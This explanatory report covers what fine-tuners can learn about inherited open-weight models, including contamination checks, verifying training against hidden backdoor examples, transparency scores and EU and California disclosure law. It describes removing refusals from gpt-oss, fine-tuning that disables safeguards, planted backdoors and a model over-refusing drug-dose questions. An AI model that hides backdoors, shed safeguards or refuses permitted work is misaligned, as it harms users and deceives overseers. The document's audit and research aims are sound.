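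The result, gpt-oss-20b-base, continues ordinary text without reasoning first. It gives instructions that the original would refuse to give, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. Some effects of the tuning remained, though. The model sometimes answered as a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant, and it could still reason with the original chat template, though less well.

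Morris claimed to have recovered the pretrained model's distribution "with some error", meaning roughly the same probabilities for the next token, and not its weights. The difference is easy to see in the notation used earlier. OpenAI's tuning added some change $T$ to the pretrained weights, and Morris added a further change $L$:

$$\theta_{\text{Morris}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+T+L$$

This equals $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ only if $L=-T$. But $L$ is a low-rank change to three layers, learned from public web pages, while OpenAI's tuning presumably altered weights throughout the network. Very different weights can produce similar text, so similar text is weak evidence of similar weights. No one outside OpenAI can measure the "error", because that requires the original checkpoint.

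For the same reason, gpt-oss-20b-base can't reveal what OpenAI's tuning changed. Subtracting it from the released model gives

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{Morris}}=-L$$

which is only Morris's own change with the sign reversed. Someone could still train it on domain data and graft the update onto the original gpt-oss. Whether this would avoid the damage of direct training is an open question. The Olmo experiments give some reason for doubt, since only the update learned before instruction tuning worked well there, and Morris's weights are still close to the tuned ones.

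### Questions that Olmo 3's data can answer

Suppose a firm plans to test Olmo 3 on 500 questions about contracts and wants to know whether the model has seen them. The firm can split each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and search for those runs in the published pretraining text, SFT examples, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning prompts. If 60 questions have a match, and the model answers 90% of those and 70% of the other 440 correctly, its overall score is 72.4%, but 70% is the fairer estimate of how it will do on new questions.

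The search misses paraphrases and translations, and the matched questions may have been easier. But with gpt-oss, the firm couldn't run the search at all. It could instead give the model the first half of each question and see whether it completes the rest. This would catch some memorised questions, but a model that fails to recite a question may still have trained on it.

The same data can help a medical firm work out why its parent model refuses legitimate questions about drug doses. With Olmo 3, the firm could check how such questions are answered in the SFT data and on both sides of the preference pairs. If it finds hundreds of refusals among the preferred answers, they are a likely cause. If it finds none, the model has probably generalised from refusals on other subjects, so removing dose questions from the data would not help. To test the first explanation, the firm could remove the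 examples containing those refusals and retrain from the checkpoint before the stage that used them.

A fine-tuner can read every answer that Qwen3 32B wrote for Olmo 3's preference pairs, but can't see the preference data used to train Qwen3 32B.

### The 2025 Transparency Index

Olmo 3 is unusual, judging by *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual survey of developers. The index checked 13 companies against 100 items of information that a developer could disclose. None is specifically about preference pairs or reward models. The closest are among the 12 items on data acquisition, which include the sources of human-written and synthetic data and the instructions given to data workers. Another five items cover properties of the data, such as its size and whether outsiders can access it.

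The table gives the percentage of items that some of the companies disclosed.

| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33 | 20 | 20 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 32 |

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all publish weights, but the only thing each disclosed about its data was the size of the dataset. No company, including IBM, disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which the firm with the contract questions would need to know.

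These scores are only a rough guide to the four releases compared above. The index covers Qwen 3 but not Qwen3.5, and OpenAI's closed o3 but not gpt-oss. It excludes Moonshot and non-profits such as the Allen Institute.

Wan and colleagues also report that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and conclude that transparency has got worse. The drop is weak evidence for this, because 55 of the 100 items were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made some items stricter. Better evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported how much computing its training took, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was among the highest.

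### Why published data are not proof

A developer who publishes a model with a dataset of a million clean examples could have trained the model on those examples plus 200 more that plant a backdoor. Nobody reading the dataset would find the extra examples, because the developer left them out of the published dataset. A digital signature or file fingerprint on the weights shows that the fine-tuner downloaded the file the developer released, but not how the developer made it.

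The most direct check is to rerun the training and see whether it produces the same weights. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, repeating only the stages after pretraining would cost around \$440,000, based on the developers' figures of about \$2 per processor-hour. At the same price, the 2.1 million processor-hours that OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b would cost \$4.2 million, but no outsider could repeat that run without the training data.

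A faithful rerun of the training won't produce identical weights unless someone has carefully controlled the arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't hold the extra 1. Subtracting first gives 1. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in different orders on different runs, and the tiny differences grow over thousands of updates. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because a small change in probability can lead the model to write a different word and then a different answer, which changes the training data for the next update.

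A checker therefore has to accept some difference between the two sets of weights, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a small change within that margin. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that careful control of rounding can eliminate this difference. They trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia processor and got exactly the same result, though Olmo 3 32B is more than 270 times as large.

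Checking short stretches of a run is cheaper and leaves less time for errors to grow. The developer saves checkpoints along the way, and the checker picks some at random, repeats the training up to the next one and compares. If the run has $N$ stretches, the developer tampered with $m$ of them, and the checker repeats $s$, the chance of catching at least one is about

$$P(\text{caught})\approx1-\left(1-\frac{s}{N}\right)^{m}$$

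Repeating 100 of 1,000 stretches of training would detect tampering about 65% of the time if the developer altered ten stretches, but only 10% of the time if the developer altered one. Since a backdoor may need little training, spot checks are better at detecting a largely false dataset than at detecting a brief addition.

To restart a run exactly, the checker needs the optimiser's running averages, the order of the examples and the random numbers used, as well as the weights. Olmo 3 comes closer to allowing this than most releases, but its published pretraining mixes are only reconstructions, so an exact rerun from the beginning isn't possible.

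Cryptographic proofs let others check training without repeating it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the dataset without revealing it. The developer then produces a proof that each update followed from the previous weights and the committed data under the stated training rule. Anyone can check this proof quickly. If the data are public, they can also check whether the data match the fingerprint, and a mismatch would expose the 200 extra examples.

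The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to produce. In 2024, Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, could produce one for an image classifier with 10 million parameters in about 15 minutes per training update. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, one update of a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 33 days. Language models also use much larger batches of data, which would add to that time. Later systems may be faster.

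If the developer keeps the data secret, a proof of this kind shows that the weights came from some fixed dataset, but not that the dataset is harmless. The developer would then have to let an auditor inspect the dataset or prove specific facts about it, such as that no committed example contains a given phrase. If the run started from somebody else's tuned model, the proof covers only the training after that point.

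### Why developers keep the data private

Copyright is probably the most pressing reason developers withhold training data. Wan and colleagues say that ongoing lawsuits discourage disclosure, and they cite Anthropic's \$1.5 billion settlement in one such case. But the copyright risk applies much more to books and web pages used in pretraining than to preference pairs that a developer paid people to write or generated with its own models. A developer that trained on a competitor's outputs may have other legal worries, and publishing the data would make those outputs easier to spot.

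Competition is a stronger reason for secrecy, especially about preference data, because good examples are expensive to produce and a rival could copy them quickly. Wan and colleagues reply that all developers face the same pressures, yet IBM disclosed all 34 of the items about how it built its model, so secrecy is largely a choice. That reply is only partly convincing, because IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at \$10 million, and a company whose main asset is a leading model has more to lose. One company declined to take part in the index because it considered such transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to enterprises. This argument is weaker, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to enterprises.

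Privacy is a good reason to withhold real conversations, which can contain medical details or confidential documents, because removing names often isn't enough to protect the people involved. It is a weaker reason to withhold preference pairs written entirely by models, and it doesn't justify withholding the instructions given to raters.

The misuse argument against publishing examples of harmful requests and refusals is that they could help attackers work around a model's safeguards. Publishing them adds less risk when the model's weights are open, because attackers can fine-tune the model instead. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some examples are dangerous in themselves, such as detailed questions about making pathogens, but a developer could withhold those and publish the rest.

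Partial disclosure is less burdensome than full publication and meets most of these objections. A developer could publish its rater instructions and name its judge models. It could also search its private data for a customer's test questions and report only how many appeared there, though the customer would have to trust the count.

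## Who is legally required to document an inherited model

OpenAI, Alibaba and Moonshot largely chose for themselves how much to publish about their preference tuning. The EU's AI Act limits that choice by placing duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A provider is any company, wherever it is based, that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

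A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb: training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. For an ordinary language model, the Commission estimates the operations as

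$$C\approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, comes to about $2.5\times10^{23}$ and so counts as general-purpose.

### What the parent's developer has to write down

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of that part of the Act, lists four duties:

| Duty | Who can read the result | Does it still apply to open-source models? | What it would reveal about preference tuning |
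|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities, on request | No | Design choices and what the model is meant to optimise |
| Information for firms building on the model | Those firms | No | Type and origin of the data, in general terms |
| Copyright policy | The public, if the provider publishes it | Yes | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | Yes | Which AI models gave feedback, and a description of human-labelled data |

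The technical documentation would help a fine-tuner most. *Annex XI*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires it to include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is "designed to optimise for", and the computing used. Providers of the most powerful models must also describe alignment and fine-tuning where applicable. A regulator could use the documentation to investigate why a model refuses questions about drug doses, but a medical firm that downloaded the model has no right to see it.

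Firms that build on a model get a shorter document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires it to cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it, but not the design choices, what the model was optimised for or the amount of computing used. Providers can also protect trade secrets, so a line such as "comparisons of answers by paid contractors" might be enough to describe the preference data.

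Providers of open-source models can skip both documents. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that such releases are already transparent. But it keeps the other two duties because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about training data. Nor does it necessarily reveal much about preference tuning. The exemption spares small groups a good deal of paperwork, but companies as large as Alibaba can also use it.

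The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. It also depends on the licence. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B under Apache 2.0, which has no commercial restrictions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some large businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and the Commission says limits of this kind disqualify a licence. Moonshot therefore probably has to give firms that build on K3 the information in Annex XII.

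### What the public summary asks about preferences

A fine-tuner of a fully open-source model can count on seeing only one of these documents, the summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, explicitly including alignment and fine-tuning.

The form covers preference data in two sections. Under synthetic data, providers must name any general-purpose model on the market whose outputs they trained on directly, including through AI feedback in reinforcement learning. Under other sources, they must describe human-generated data from reinforcement learning and datasets they paid people to label. A summary for Olmo 3 would have to name Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers and scored open-ended chat. OpenAI didn't state in its model card for gpt-oss who or what scored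 the answers, so a full summary would reveal more than the card does.

The form doesn't require the rater instructions, examples of preference pairs or the weight given to each reward. To protect trade secrets, the Commission left out the exact data mix and the precise details of how providers curate data and train models. A legal fine-tuner could therefore learn that another company's model had rated the parent model's answers, but not whether it had rated cautious advice above direct advice.

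Many familiar parent models may not have a summary yet, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish one for any model placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are among these models. If providers can't recover some of the information despite their best efforts, they can state and justify the gap. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may check that a provider has completed the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

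### What changed in the summer of 2026

An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 but did not change the four duties. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment changes only one paragraph of the chapter on general-purpose models, which covers how the Commission assesses voluntary codes of practice.

The change on 2 August 2026 matters more because the Commission can now enforce duties that had applied for a year. It can demand information, access a model for testing, and order the provider to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions. A firm that has built a product on a model can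 file a reasoned complaint if the provider breaks the rules. A complaint might get a missing summary published, but it wouldn't increase the amount of information the form requires.

The amendment also rewrote a rule for "high-risk" systems, which could give some fine-tuners more leverage. The maker of such a system and the supplier of any AI model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of many open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, and breaches can now lead to fines.

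A firm could in principle use this rule to ask about preference tuning if it needed the answer to show that its system was safe, but someone who downloads Qwen under a standard licence never negotiates with Alibaba. The rule also covers only certain uses, and it has not yet taken effect for any of them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the starting dates as December 2027 for fields such as the administration of justice, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A research tool for judges would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary drafting tool for law firms probably wouldn't.

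### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify how much someone can change a model before becoming the provider of a new one. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses the share of computing:

$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{parent}}$$

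If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the parent's training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations (about $3.3\times10^{24}$) for a parent with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ (about $3.3\times10^{22}$) for any other general-purpose parent. These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold. Fine-tuners above it have to document only their own changes and new training data. Their public summary must also name the parent model and link to its summary if it has one. They don't have to explain how the developer set the parent model's preferences, which is reasonable because they usually don't know.

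If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use inside the EU, a firm that still builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document training that only the original developer can describe.

### A worked estimate for Thomson

The Thomson legal model shows how much can depend on what a parent's developer discloses. According to *Thomson*, the team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips available, and the final training run took three weeks. If every chip ran throughout at an assumed average of $0.9\times10^{15}$ operations per second, the total is

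$$368\times1{,}814{,}400\ \text{s}\times0.9\times10^{15}\approx6\times10^{23}$$

The assumed speed is about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak in a common 16-bit format. At that speed, the run could have used at most $6\times10^{23}$, and the true figure is probably lower. Chips often wait for data, and in reinforcement learning they spend much of their time generating answers. Unless the parent has systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to updating the weights, which may exclude generating answers.

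A second estimate is based on the number of training tokens. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. With the 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, the formula gives $2\times10^{22}$ operations. This estimate is low because it leaves out the preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

The computing used to train the parent is harder to estimate. The table uses three possible amounts of training text for Qwen3.5, none of which is confirmed. Two of them, 18 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, come from the European Commission's worked examples for unnamed models. The estimates are also based on the assumption that the parent's later tuning added little computing.

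| What Thomson Reuters knows about Qwen3.5 | Threshold | Result at $6\times10^{23}$ | Result at $2\times10^{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 36 trillion tokens | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| About 18 trillion tokens | $6.1\times10^{23}$ | Too close to call | Not a provider |
| About 10 trillion tokens | $3.4\times10^{23}$ | Provider | Not a provider |
| No estimate possible, no systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | Provider | Not a provider |
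| No estimate possible, systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | Not a provider | Not a provider |

Missing information about the parent could therefore change the legal result. If Thomson Reuters can show that Qwen3.5 trained on 36 trillion tokens, Thomson is well below the threshold. If it can't make any estimate and Qwen3.5 has no systemic risk, the high figure for Thomson is 18 times the threshold. With all 368 chips running, Thomson would stay below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than about 2% of their peak speed.

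The Commission expects compute estimates to be accurate to within 30%, and it might argue that an estimate is always possible because the parameter counts are public and the formula is simple. However, the public summary gives the amount of text only in broad ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", and the table shows how much the estimate can vary above that threshold. The exact compute figure belongs in the documentation for authorities, which a fine-tuner can't read and an open-source developer may not have to write. Publishing that figure would settle most of the uncertainty.

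The result also depends on which parameters are counted. With all 397 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives $8.6\times10^{25}$, which would put Qwen3.5 far above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model like Qwen3.5, counting only the 17 billion active parameters is the better approximation.

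### What a computing threshold misses

The Commission calls computing an imperfect measure but prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. Snowdon, the politically realigned version of Qwen3.5, shows why it is imperfect. The realignment took about 210 GPU-hours, or roughly $7\times10^{20}$ operations at the speed assumed above. That is 2% of even the lowest threshold, yet the realignment made the model much less safe on adversarial prompts. The one-third rule is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a change that used so little computing as significant, but a fine-tuner relying on the threshold alone would conclude that it had no duties.

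Cursor, by contrast, probably passed the Commission's threshold. It estimates that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi parent, which would make Cursor's own share three times the parent's, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offered Composer 2 in the EU and the model counts as general-purpose, it would have had to publish a summary naming Kimi K2.5 by the time the model reached that market. Cursor could also face the systemic-risk duties, because a model's total includes the computing behind the weights it started from. Composer 2's total would pass $10^{25}$ if K2.5 alone took more than $2.5\times10^{24}$.

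Tenet's training was much lighter, so Harvey almost certainly has no such duty to name Kimi K3. This rule is most likely to apply to the companies that trained the parent model most heavily. It lets a company leave the parent unnamed after light training, even though the resulting model may inherit more of the parent's behaviour.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, applies to fine-tuners much more easily. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in California to post documentation of their training data online. "Developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, and fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. The law has no computing threshold and no general exemption for open-source models, so it could apply to Thomson, Tenet and Composer.

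The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets, covering their sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of labels. The developer could therefore describe a preference dataset as "pairs of answers marked better or worse", and a legal firm reading that wouldn't learn why one answer was better.

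The law covers data "used by the developer" to train the system. On the most natural reading, Thomson Reuters has to describe its own legal documents and preference pairs, and Alibaba has to describe its data for Qwen. A fine-tuner would then have both descriptions but still not have either company's rater instructions. The law sets no penalty of its own. Its definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a clinical model made only for them may not need any documentation.

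### The House report on Chinese models

Federal politicians have focused on where models come from. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report, which creates no legal duties, followed a seven-month investigation that drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor.

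They found that such models are already widely used in the US economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download, adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Composer 2's launch and the many Hugging Face models with no documented parent support this.

The chairs warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. The experiments with planted backdoors support the claim that tests can miss such problems, but the same problems could arise in an American model. Part of the report's evidence is in a classified annex, so the public can't assess it.

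The chairs also argue that a company that adopts a model brings in its developer's priorities and assumptions. Preference tuning does work this way, but a developer's country was a poor guide to its model's score on Thomson Reuters' neutrality test. GLM-5.2, which did well on that test, comes from Zhipu, which the report discusses in an annex on the Chinese military's cyber force. A good score on political questions doesn't settle concerns about cyberattacks or links to the state, which need separate evidence.

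Thomson's developers take a very different view of Chinese parent models, treating an open-weight model as a starting point that a company can retrain towards its own values, run on its own computers and later replace. The realignment of Qwen3.5 partly supports this view, although it had side effects. The House report acknowledges that firms choose Chinese models for their cost, the ease of customising them and the lack of a competitive American alternative.

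The report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. With a reliable inventory, a hospital that buys a renamed derivative from a supplier could look up the parent and run the right tests. But the inventory wouldn't show how Moonshot or Alibaba had trained the parent's preferences. Switching to an American parent such as gpt-oss wouldn't help with that either.
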